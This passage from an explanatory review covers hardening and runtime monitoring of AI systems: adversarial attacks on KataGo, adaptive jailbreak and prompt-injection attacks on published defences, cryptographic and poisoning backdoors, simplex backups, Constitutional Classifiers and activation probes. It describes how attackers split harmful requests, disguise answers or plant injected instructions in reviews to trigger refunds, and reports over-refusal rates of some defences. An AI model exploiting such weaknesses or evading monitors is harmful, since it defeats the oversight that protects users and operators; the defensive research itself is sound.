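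*AttentionSwitch* (2026) provides stronger evidence against the third premise. It describes a defence that adjusts selected parts of a language model. One version, trained only on plainly worded harmful requests, rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. Another, trained on two families of jailbreaks as well, rejected 96.6%. The defence had evidently learned something more general than the wording of known jailbreaks, though it also wrongly refused about 10% of the harmless requests in a test for excessive caution. However, the rejection rates were measured on existing attacks, and an attacker who targets this particular defence might do better.

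### KataGo and its hardened versions

Go should be a favourable case for hardening. The best programs are far stronger than any human, an opponent can only place a stone or pass, and the programs train against an opponent that is trying to win. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself and chooses moves by searching through possible continuations.

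In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, called an adversary, solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked mainly when KataGo wasn't searching ahead. The researchers blocked the trick with a hand-written rule and trained another adversary, which found a worse flaw. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring.

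This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, after training with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Yet amateurs could beat it. Human experts learned the ring strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by adding positions from the ring attack to the program's training. The retrained program never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further against it, which raised the adversary's win rate from 0% to 92% and took 8% as much computing power as the defence. Another adversary exploited an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The developer added examples of the newer attacks to the training, but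 a further adversary still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched very deeply.

Tseng and colleagues also tried two defences of their own. In the first, an adversary and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The final defender usually beat all the earlier adversaries, but the ninth adversary won 42% of games against it even under deep search. An adversary that had played no part in those rounds won 81% of games at a moderate search depth, after training with less than 5% of the defender's computing power. The second defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the type that most language models use. The new program played at a professional level but also lost to the ring attack.

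To a human player, most of these attacks look like the same trick and are about equally easy to stop. But the rings of stones can differ in size, position and what lies inside them, and the programs seem to have learned the versions they were shown without learning what those versions had in common. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause. KataGo rarely encounters such rings when it plays itself, so it gets little practice with them. A reworded jailbreak may get past a retrained chatbot for the same reason.

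In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) made some progress by mixing transformer layers with the older kind so that the network could take in the whole board. On 24 recorded games from the original attack, this cut the attack's estimated success from 70% to 24%. However, earlier hardened programs also did well against old attacks and lost only when somebody trained a new one. There appears to be no published test of this design against a newly trained adversary. Hardening clearly failed in Go between 2022 and 2024, but those results don't settle how a program hardened today would do.

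*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar result for a model that corrects errors in quantum computers. After adversarial training, successful attacks on the model's main weak point fell by 96%. A newly trained attacker then found a weak point that the first attacker had not used.

### The attacker moves second

A developer has to settle on a defence before releasing it, but an attacker can then examine the finished product and try different attacks until one works. Tests against a fixed list of old attacks do not account for this adaptation. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored their attacks to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations had found attack success rates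 near zero for the majority. They deliberately gave the attackers ample computing power, so the result is better evidence that the defences can fail than of how hard they are to break.

Developers can train on the new attacks, but attackers can then adapt to the updated defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes a benchmark that automates this cycle for prompt injection. An automated attacker rewords its hidden instructions until they get past whichever defence is in place. If the developer trains a detector on the reworded versions, the attacker runs again against that detector.

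The best results in that benchmark came from CaMeL and ROPE, two designs that restrict where the details of each action may come from instead of trying to recognise malicious text. For example, if an assistant reads an invoice and forwards it to the accounts department, the address could come from the user's request but never from the invoice. A line in the invoice asking for a copy to go elsewhere would then have no effect, however it was worded. This is the best reply to the fourth premise, because an attacker gains much less from studying a rule that doesn't depend on wording. But the rule protects only the details it restricts, so hidden text in the invoice might still make the assistant summarise it wrongly.

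The attacker's advantage also depends on access. An attacker who has downloaded a model can experiment on it in private for as long as they like, but if they can only send queries to a company's servers, the company can see those queries and block the account or change the defence partway through. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that it may be practical to defend a model that attackers can only query, at least if they get few queries. So the fourth premise is strongest for open-weight models and for defences that never change after release.

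### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The first four premises concern unintended flaws, while the fifth concerns sabotage. A mathematical proof supports the fifth, but it covers less than people sometimes assume.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a dishonest outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company keeps a secret key and delivers a model that does well on the bank's tests. With the key, the company can get the model to approve any application by changing the application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested.

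Their first theorem concerns a bank that can run the model but not look inside it. It relies on digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. In outline, the backdoored model behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature. Assuming that secure signature schemes exist, the theorem has these consequences:

- A dishonest trainer can add such a backdoor to any classifier.
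- Nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers.
- Seeing some altered inputs does not help anyone to produce new ones.

"Feasibly" here means with any algorithm whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A tester could find the backdoor by trying every input, but no tester has the unlimited time this could take. The backdoor can also survive further training, so the bank can't count on removing it by continuing to train the model on its own data.

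The second group of results covers a bank that can inspect the model's weights, but only for two simple kinds of model: a method called random Fourier features, and a neural network with a single hidden layer whose weights start out random. The trainer follows the standard procedure on the real data and tampers only with the random numbers that go into it. No efficient test can then distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one, even with full access to its weights and training data. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. For the first kind of model, these are problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). For the second, the problem is finding a hidden cluster in a random network. The proofs don't extend to large language models, which have many layers and train differently.

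*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows a further limit on the threat from backdoors planted only through the labels of poisoned training examples. The attacker has a secret rule that decides which inputs trigger the backdoor, and the model has to learn this rule from the examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the rule by running the same training procedure. If the attacker's backdoor responds wrongly to at most 5% of triggers and at most 5% of other inputs, the defender's copy of the rule will also be wrong at most 5% of the time. The attacker therefore can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

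Kaneko checked this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret rule was easy, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When the rule was based on a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

This result helps developers who worry about poisoned data, but the defender still needs representative examples of triggers, which a defender who doesn't suspect a backdoor won't have. Reconstructing the rule also differs from noticing that a backdoor exists. And the result doesn't apply to an attacker who can write the weights directly or tamper with the randomness of training, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions. The fifth premise therefore matters most to people who use a model somebody else trained, and much less to a developer who controls the whole training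 process.

### Guarantees inside a threat model

For some models, researchers can prove that no attack of a stated kind will succeed, which is called certified robustness. A typical certificate for an image classifier guarantees that the classifier's answer for a given picture will stay the same if an attacker changes the picture by less than a certain amount. The guarantee covers every change below that limit, including ones nobody has thought of, so it avoids the problem of testing inputs one at a time.

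Randomised smoothing is one way to get such a guarantee. The system adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and takes the majority answer. A small change to the input can shift the vote only slightly, so it can't overturn a large enough majority. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a version of this method as a protection against backdoors. It works if the defender knows a limit on how much the attacker will change the input. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare a backdoor that uses a larger change. Adding much more noise in response may make the model useless even on honest inputs.

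Any certificate covers only a specified set of changes to the input, so it can remain true while an attacker succeeds with a change outside that set. This is probably common in practice, since Evtimov and colleagues doubt that real attackers keep to small changes. A useful set is harder to define for text. Adding "not" to a sentence changes three letters and reverses its meaning, while a complete rewording may preserve the meaning, so a guarantee about small changes to the text would cover few of the inputs that matter. A certificate also guarantees only that the model's answer won't change, and that answer may have been wrong to begin with.

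### Finding the flaws first

Developers can also use AI to attack their own systems before release. They have advantages over outside attackers because they can start earlier, can see the weights, and may have far more computing power. Anthropic's Mythos found many old flaws in ordinary software, so it's reasonable to hope that AI can find many in learned models too.

Automated attackers have become quite capable. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes an attacking model and a defending model that trained against each other. The attacker wrote ten prompts for each harmful request, without refining them, and did about as well as established methods that refine theirs by trial and error. The defender resisted this attacker fairly well, but because it had trained against the same attacker, the result is weak evidence of how it would cope with a different one. Jones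 and colleagues' forecasts could also help here, by showing developers which of several attacking models to give more computing time.

The nine rounds of training in Go were a form of automated red-teaming, which can make a system look more robust than it is. In three rounds, the new adversary did rather badly, so the defender looked robust. The ninth adversary, which trained for longer, could beat all three defenders. Tseng and colleagues concluded that these defenders were no stronger than the final one, and that their original adversaries had become stuck on poor strategies. A red team may find nothing because the system is strong or because the red team is weak, and the result alone doesn't show which.

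Red-teaming results also go out of date when the model changes. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that robustness improved from one model to the next, then fell below its starting point in a minor update. A developer would therefore have to repeat the search for every release. Automated red-teaming can find many flaws before attackers do, which is a strong reason to use it, but no 2026 result shows it finding all of them in a general-purpose system.

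### What hardening achieves

Hardening can make attacks harder to find. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the Go research, reports that finding new attacks on the hardened programs took more computing power than finding attacks on the original KataGo. But when the program hardened over nine rounds searched only a little, the fresh adversary learned to beat it sooner than the first ring adversary had learned to beat the original. The benefit appeared when the program searched further. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, a page of example games from the project, the fresh adversary's win rate dropped from 81% to 4% when the program searched eight times as many positions per move. The ninth adversary, a different attacker, won 42% of games even when the program searched much further than that.

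A gain of that kind may make an attack not worth the effort. But hardening can't show that no flaw remains. Clean tests limit the failure rate only for inputs like the ones tested, a certificate covers only the changes it names, and a red team can report only what it found with the methods and money it had. It can support a more modest claim, like FAR.AI's about how much its testers could spend on Claude Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak.

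## What a runtime monitor observes and what it compares it with

A runtime monitor detects problems by comparing what it observes in a running system with a reference. It receives the real inputs, including an attacker's, whereas testers have to guess before release which inputs will matter. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues point out in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* that the running system supplies its own test cases, so the main remaining difficulty is deciding what counts as a failure.

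Detecting a model's errors at runtime is hard because the right answer is rarely available at the time. If a hospital's model labels a scan healthy, the true diagnosis may arrive months later or never. The monitor has to rely on something it can measure immediately, such as how much the scan differs from the ones the model was trained on, and treat a large difference as a sign that the label may be wrong.

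Monitoring in this sense requires a person or a program to compare logs with some reference, not just collect them. Without that comparison, an airline may have a record of every booking its chatbot leaked and still first hear of the leak from a journalist. Even if the comparison happens a day late, the airline can close the attacker's account and look for the flaw, though it can't take back what the chatbot has already revealed.

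Tracking accuracy over time is often called monitoring, but it is also a different job from detecting attacks. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 works and found that performance and drift get much more attention, and have more mature tools, than matters such as fairness and privacy. If a spam filter's accuracy falls from 98% to 95% over a few months, its owners will see the drop on a chart and retrain the filter. But if an attacker gets one fraudulent message past the filter, the chart won't visibly change. A monitor meant to catch attacks therefore has to assess individual cases, or at least individual accounts.

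### Where a monitor looks

*Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, a 2021 survey of vision systems for robots, sorts monitors by whether they check the model's inputs, its internal activations or its outputs. Activations are the numbers a model computes between input and output. A monitor can check two more things when a language model uses tools and serves registered customers.

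| Place | What a monitor there can use | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The request and any retrieved text, before the model responds | How this particular model will respond |
| Activations | The model's own processing of the text | Harm that leaves no recognisable trace in those numbers |
| Outputs | The answer itself | Actions the system has already taken |
| Tool calls | The exact action, before it happens | Harm done through text alone |
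| Account history | Patterns across many requests | An attack that needs one request, or one spread over many accounts |

An input monitor can work with any model, which makes it easy to build and replace, but *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) notes that without examining the model, it's hard to predict which inputs it will get wrong. Activations come from the model itself, but only someone who runs the model can read them. A company that rents a language model over the internet can normally monitor only the other four places.

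Tool calls are easier to monitor than free text, which can be harmful in many ways, because they are precise. A request to transfer money, for example, has an amount and a recipient. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes a gateway between a model and its tools that checks each request's format, checks that the conditions for the action hold, and tries the action in a simulator before running it on real equipment. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a similar gate for changes that an agent proposes to a company's cloud computers. The gate can reliably enforce the approval procedure, but its assessment of whether a change is sensible is only probabilistic.

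An account's history matters when no single request looks bad. In Anthropic's threat model, attackers seeking weapons would need dozens of queries over weeks, and many of those queries might look like a student's.

Monitoring every part of a system for every problem would take a lot of resources, so Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest using a threat model to choose what to monitor. They warn against leaving out an input that can combine with another. Some jailbreaks pair an image with a written request, and a monitor that checks only the text may not detect them.

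### What it compares with

A monitor also needs a reference, which can be a collection of known attacks, a rule about permitted outcomes, or a description of normal use. It can use any of these at any of the five places. For example, a monitor on the tool calls of a shop's assistant could check refunds against a list of accounts that fraudsters have used, a rule that refunds go back to the card used for the purchase, or a record of how large refunds usually are.

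A monitor can catch repeated attacks by checking for matches with a list of known ones. This would have been enough to catch the old jailbreak that still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A classifier trained on known attacks can also recognise variations, so it may reveal an unknown flaw if the attack exploiting that flaw resembles an earlier one. The classifier is weakest against a method that doesn't closely resemble anything in its training data.

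A monitor that enforces a rule about outcomes can catch an exploit nobody has seen before, as long as the exploit ends in something the rule forbids. It can't catch harm that nobody thought to forbid. Applying the rule can also depend on facts that the monitor can't observe. For example, Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers for Fable 5 divide requests into four categories, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. In between are activities such as breaking into a network to test its defences, which is a crime unless the network's owner agreed to it. The conversation often doesn't show whether the owner agreed, so Anthropic blocks such requests for now.

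A monitor can compare activity with a model of normal use, which requires neither examples of attacks nor a list of harms. The monitor learns what ordinary cases look like and flags those that differ statistically. Of these references, only this one can reveal a flaw whose exploit and consequences are both new. But the exploit has to look unusual at the point the monitor observes, and many don't, as Jibunoh and colleagues warned about zero-day attacks on ordinary software. Legitimate users also do unusual things, which can cause false alarms.

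### A new exploit with a familiar result

Suppose somebody discovers a new trick, an odd style of product review that makes the shop's assistant request a £400 refund to a card the reviewer chooses. A filter trained on past prompt injections passes the review because it resembles nothing in the training data. A monitor that looks for departures from normal use passes the refund because the shop issues hundreds a day and £400 is not an unusual amount. But before any money moves, a few lines of ordinary code compare the card in the request with the card that paid for the order, and block the refund because the two don't match.

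The code that stopped the refund contains no information about reviews or language models, and it would also have stopped a dishonest employee. The staff had no reason to look for a problem until the code stopped the refund. They now know that something went wrong and have the conversation in which it happened, but they still have to work out what it was.

But the refund check covers only one outcome, and the flaw may allow others. If the same style of review can make the assistant recite a customer's address, the check will never run. An attacker could also order a coat, keep it and get the assistant to refund the card used to pay, which the rule allows. To prevent that, the shop would need another rule, such as requiring the warehouse to receive the coat before the assistant issues a refund.

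The refund rule, like a bank's cap on transfers, works because software can read the outcome directly. When the outcome is free text, a learned model has to judge whether it is forbidden. Engineers who worked on aircraft and robots started with directly readable outcomes, which are easier to check.

### Runtime verification and activation patterns

Runtime verification means checking a running system against a stated requirement. One part of the monitor measures what the system is doing, and another compares the measurements with the requirement and decides whether the system meets it. The result can trigger an alarm or a fallback. For example, a lift must never move with its doors open. A small program can read the door sensor and the motor many times a second and cut the power if the motor runs while the doors are open. Aviation and partly automated cars use similar methods.

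Unlike the lift, which has a sensor for what matters, a car's camera system that reports a stop sign has no second sensor that detects stop signs. If the car had one, it would use that sensor instead. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) therefore checked whether the network was processing an image in a way that it had processed training images.

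Their method relies on the fact that many of the units in a common type of network, called neurons, are either on (producing a positive number) or off (producing zero). It has three steps:

1. After training, run the training images through the network again. For each image it classifies correctly, record which neurons near the output are on.
2. Group the recorded patterns by class, so that there is one collection for "car" and another for "lorry". Widen each collection by adding every pattern that differs from a recorded one in at most γ neurons, where γ is a small number such as 2. The researchers call the result the network's "comfort zone" for that class.
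3. In use, when the network answers "car", look up the current pattern in the car collection. If it isn't there, warn that the answer has no close precedent in training.

In the paper's illustration, a network labels a scooter as a car, but the scooter's pattern matches none of those recorded for cars, so the monitor raises a warning.

The choice of γ determines how useful the warnings are. On a standard set of handwritten digits, the network got 1.19% of images wrong. With γ at 0, the monitor flagged 7.66% of the images, and about one in nine of those was a real error. With γ at 2, it flagged only 0.6%, and nearly a third of those were errors. These figures imply that the monitor caught about 69% of the network's errors with γ at 0 and about 16% with γ at 2. On stop signs, with γ at 3, 55% of the warnings were right. That result is rough because the stop sign percentages would fit a sample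 of just 240 images, with 11 flagged.

Cheng and colleagues emphasise that the monitor warns only when a pattern really is absent from the collection. That makes it easier to certify than a detector that is itself a learned model. But the monitor can still warn about a correct answer or miss a wrong one. The experiments also used ordinary images rather than attacks. Someone who knew the recorded patterns could look for an input that produces a wrong answer with a familiar pattern.

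Later versions changed what the monitor records. One design in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) stores the lowest and highest value that each neuron reached on the training data. *Outside the Box* (2019) builds a separate reference for each class from correctly classified examples. A working group from Airbus, Renault, the French railways and other companies called monitors of this kind a continuing research topic whose reliability nobody could guarantee (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, 2021).

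### Handing control to something simpler

An alarm is of little use in an aircraft that is seconds from the ground, so the simplex architecture gives the monitor a backup controller to switch to. A powerful but not fully trusted controller runs the system most of the time, while the monitor checks for danger. If danger approaches, the monitor switches control to a simpler, trusted controller, and it can switch back afterwards.

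*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up. The main controller can be a neural network, a complicated program or a human pilot. The design is attractive against unknown flaws because the monitor doesn't have to identify why the controller is flying towards a hillside. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the aim is to limit the learned controller's authority without having to verify the controller.

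The monitor has to switch from the neural network to the simple backup controller early enough for the backup to succeed. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested this with a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. They calculated the range of positions and speeds from which the backup could still recover, and set the monitor to switch before the pendulum left that range. For a small rover, where no such calculation was practical, they set limits on its speed and distance from obstacles. In both cases the backup prevented failures that the neural network would have caused.

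Nesti and colleagues also kept the monitor and the backup in a protected part of the computer, separate from the network and its large supporting software, so an attacker who takes over the learned part can't simply turn off the monitor.

Proving in advance that a backup controller is safe can be difficult too. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced that proof with checks during operation, so even the backup can be a neural network. They proved the architecture safe, and in a case study it prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

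Anthropic similarly passes Fable 5's flagged requests to a weaker model. The backup was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, according to Fortune (2026), and Opus 5 by August, according to Anthropic. But the guarantees are much weaker than for an aircraft. A measured altitude triggers an aircraft's pull-up, whereas the classifier that flags requests is another learned model. The backup is also a language model that can make mistakes, and it is safer mainly because it has less knowledge that could be dangerous.

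*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls it an open question how far simplex can be applied to language models, because an agent's failures come from faulty reasoning rather than broken hardware. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper, argues that one check can't be enough. It proposes separate checks for whether an action fits the user's intent, whether it suits the state of the surroundings and whether it is physically possible, because these become checkable at different stages. It also cites VeriGuard, a system that brought the success rate of attacks close to zero by verifying a policy in advance and then checking the agent's actions against it. This result is encouraging for cases where a policy can be written precisely.

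### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to enforce a rule about outcomes when the outcome is free text. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a list of rules in plain English, which they call a constitution. It names kinds of content to block, such as help with acquiring restricted chemicals, and kinds to allow, such as school chemistry. Classifiers trained without the allowed kinds block too many innocent questions.

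A language model then turns the rules into training data:

1. A model without the usual training to refuse writes many requests in each category, and answers to them.
2. Other programs rephrase the examples, translate them and disguise them with known jailbreak methods.
3. A language model invents further attacks, and the researchers add a large pool of harmless conversations.

The researchers train two classifiers on this data. The input classifier reads the user's request before the main model answers. As the main model answers, the output classifier estimates after every token the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops. The user can therefore start reading before the whole answer has been checked.

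The reference combines rules about outcomes with the examples the classifiers learn from, including old attacks. The output classifier should still flag a plainly worded forbidden answer produced by a new jailbreak. If the rules change, the developers can generate new data and retrain the classifiers, as Anthropic did for Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026.

The paper's best-known figures come from two different systems. The first was a prototype that outsiders attacked for an estimated 3,000 hours or more (the average estimate was 4,720). Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that could get answers to ten forbidden questions. Participants submitted 113 reports, but none contained a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also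 refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product.

The second system was practical to run. It raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests it blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The people in the bounty programme had not attacked this version, so their 3,000 hours of attempts provide little direct evidence about it. Anthropic later reported that a bug bounty on the first generation of classifiers had produced one universal jailbreak.

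A programming mistake in the software around the monitor caused what looked like a universal jailbreak in one report from the prototype. The output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answers, but the software let users receive up to 128 more tokens after each flag.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

The 2025 design judged requests and answers separately, and further attacks exploited this. Some attackers broke a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. Others got the model to answer in a disguised form that looked harmless without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with an exchange classifier, which reads each part of the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It used about 50% more compute than the two separate classifiers.

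A cascade reduced the compute that monitoring required. A classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more. The first stage can raise many false alarms because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal. The first version sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

The final version replaces the low-compute classifier with an activation probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. The main model already computes these activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion weights would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8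 billion, or about 20,000 times as many.

Training a probe to judge an answer word by word is difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences. If the training treated every token in it as harmful, the probe would learn to flag harmless openings. The researchers therefore gave the most weight to the tokens with the highest scores, so that the probe could give a harmless opening a low score without much penalty. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens to keep one odd word from setting off an alarm.

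In the complete system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a separate exchange classifier. The final score combines the probe's score with the classifier's, with 55% of the weight on the probe. The combination does better than either alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

The paper compares four designs. A high-risk flaw here is an attack that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

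| Design | Attack queries | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 1,000 queries | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Cascade with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

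Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last design, and none found a universal jailbreak. The refusal figure comes from a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Anthropic estimates the added computation at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

The cost saving is large and convincing. The improvement in security is less certain, because a rate calculated from one flaw is imprecise. If the final design were as weak as the two-stage cascade, red-teamers sending 198,000 queries would still find at most one flaw about half the time. Even at the 2025 design's rate, they would find at most one about 12% of the time. These estimates treat the queries as independent attempts, which they weren't, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

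The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic compares the final design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in the earlier paper, but the version of the old design in the table had a rate of only 0.073%, and the two intermediate designs had slightly lower rates than the final one. The bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, but skilled attackers outside the programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

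### Probes in other systems

Google DeepMind also uses activation probes to detect requests to its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A probe that averages its scores over a whole prompt can miss one harmful paragraph in a hundred pages of ordinary text. Their redesigned probes rely on the highest-scoring parts of a prompt instead, which largely solved the problem.

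Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade that uses the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low, and a language model's when the score is in between. One version made fewer errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. But they report that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to the defence. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are much harder to manipulate than its answers. That may be true of Anthropic's system, but the Gemini results are a reason not to assume it of probes in general.

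A more recent probe monitors an agent's whole working session, including its tool calls. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built it for Reflection AI's model Beam in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They trained it on over a million separately labelled passages, rather than the one label per conversation that earlier probes mostly used, so that it could tell a harmful request from the harmless refusal that followed. Unlike a simple linear probe, it also carries a summary of earlier text forward from token to token.

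The researchers set the alarm threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of a set of difficult but harmless sessions. At that threshold, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a large language model reading the same text caught 72.7%. Running the probe on an additional graphics processor slowed Beam's output by only 0.6%. This is good evidence that a probe doesn't have to be the weaker stage of a cascade, although this one probably benefited from training on the same kind of labels as the test used.

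Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that an outside firm had adapted to get past Beam's own defences. With the probe in place, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The lower figure counts an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point before the response ended, even though some of the harmful text might already have reached the user. The attacks hadn't been adapted to the probe, so the replay can't measure how often attackers would succeed if they adapted to both.

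## Detecting attacks of a kind not seen before

Detecting a new attack can mean any of several tasks, and a method that does one well may be useless for another. The examples in the table come from the online shop whose assistant reads product reviews.

| Job | What the monitor assesses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a known kind of attack | One input | A review rewords a trick that the shop's filter has learned from many earlier reviews |
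| Catch an attack of a new kind | One input | A review uses a trick that nobody at the shop has met |
| Notice that a new kind of attack has begun to arrive | A series of inputs | Over a week, the hostile reviews stop resembling any trick the staff know |

A classifier trained on past attacks is weakest against the first attack of a new kind. Detecting a change across a series of inputs is easier in one respect, because evidence adds up even when each input is only slightly unusual. However, some attacks must arrive before there is enough evidence to detect the change.

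To test a detector on new attacks, researchers have to keep those attacks out of its training data. If they shuffle a collection of jailbreaks and train on half of it, that half will probably contain near copies of the test jailbreaks. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a stricter test, in which a model is trained on every type of jailbreak except one and then tested on the missing type. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) leaves out one whole dataset at a time from a collection of 18 datasets with about 105,000 samples. Even in these tests, the attacks are new only to the detector, and the result depends on how much they differ from the attacks in the training data.

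### How a detector goes out of date

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied how jailbreaks changed between February and December 2023. They collected 3,900 dated jailbreaks and 19,650 dated harmless queries. They trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. Over the next nine months, its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

The harmless queries came from users of a publicly available chatbot, and about 900 of the jailbreaks came mostly from online forums and prompt-sharing sites. The other 3,000 were partly simulated, using jailbreaks from JailbreakChat, a website where visitors voted on them. The votes recorded how popular each jailbreak was but not how much it was used. For each day, the researchers drew ten jailbreaks at random, favouring either those with the most votes or those gaining votes fastest, and combined each with a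 harmful request. The 3,000 samples used only 76 distinct jailbreaks, so many of those in the later months had already appeared earlier. The rise to 5.5% is good evidence that an unchanging detector gets worse, but a rough guide to how quickly.

### Retraining on the detector's own labels

After the first month, Piet and colleagues used the detector instead of people to label new prompts, which avoided the expense of labelling by hand. Each week, the current version sorted the new prompts into jailbreaks and harmless queries. The researchers added these prompts to the training data as if every label were correct, and trained the next version.

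With the false positive rate held at 0.1%, a detector retrained weekly on its own labels missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while one that was never updated missed about 4%. The detector retrained on its own labels performed as well as one retrained weekly on correct labels for every prompt.

The method needs enough human labels at the start and frequent retraining. When the researchers began with one week of human labels instead of a month, they couldn't get the false positive rate down to 0.1%. At 0.3%, the detector missed 2.7% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining, 4.4% with monthly retraining, and 4.5% with no retraining. With correct labels, it missed only 0.2% on either schedule. Retraining on only the half of the prompts that the detector was least sure about gave slightly worse results than not retraining.

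Self-labelling works while jailbreaks change gradually, because this week's detector can still recognise most of next week's attacks. It fails when a completely different kind appears. Suppose the detector labels 95 of the first 100 new attacks as harmless. Retraining on these labels then teaches the next version to treat attacks of this kind as harmless, and the error may become harder to remove. A person checking the labels could correct them, but the method was meant to avoid that expense.

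Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector. An attacker who did know could switch methods abruptly or try to corrupt the retraining, much as Twitter users corrupted Tay.

### Testing what a suspect prompt unlocks

The same researchers built a second detector for abrupt changes, which they call active monitoring. It relies on the fact that a universal jailbreak works for many harmful requests, however it is worded. The monitor tests a suspect prompt for this directly:

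1. It checks the model's answer with a tool that recognises harmful text, and drops the case if the answer is harmless.
2. A language model separates the prompt into the suspected jailbreak and the request that came with it. This step was right 95% of the time.
3. The monitor combines the suspected jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, each about a different type of harm, and sends the combinations to a small language model.
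4. If the answers contain at least five different types of harm, it labels the prompt a jailbreak.

Counting types of harm, rather than harmful answers, keeps the monitor from wrongly flagging some long prompts as universal jailbreaks. These prompts make the model ignore the substituted request and answer the original one again, so all ten answers may be harmful but will contain the same type of harm.

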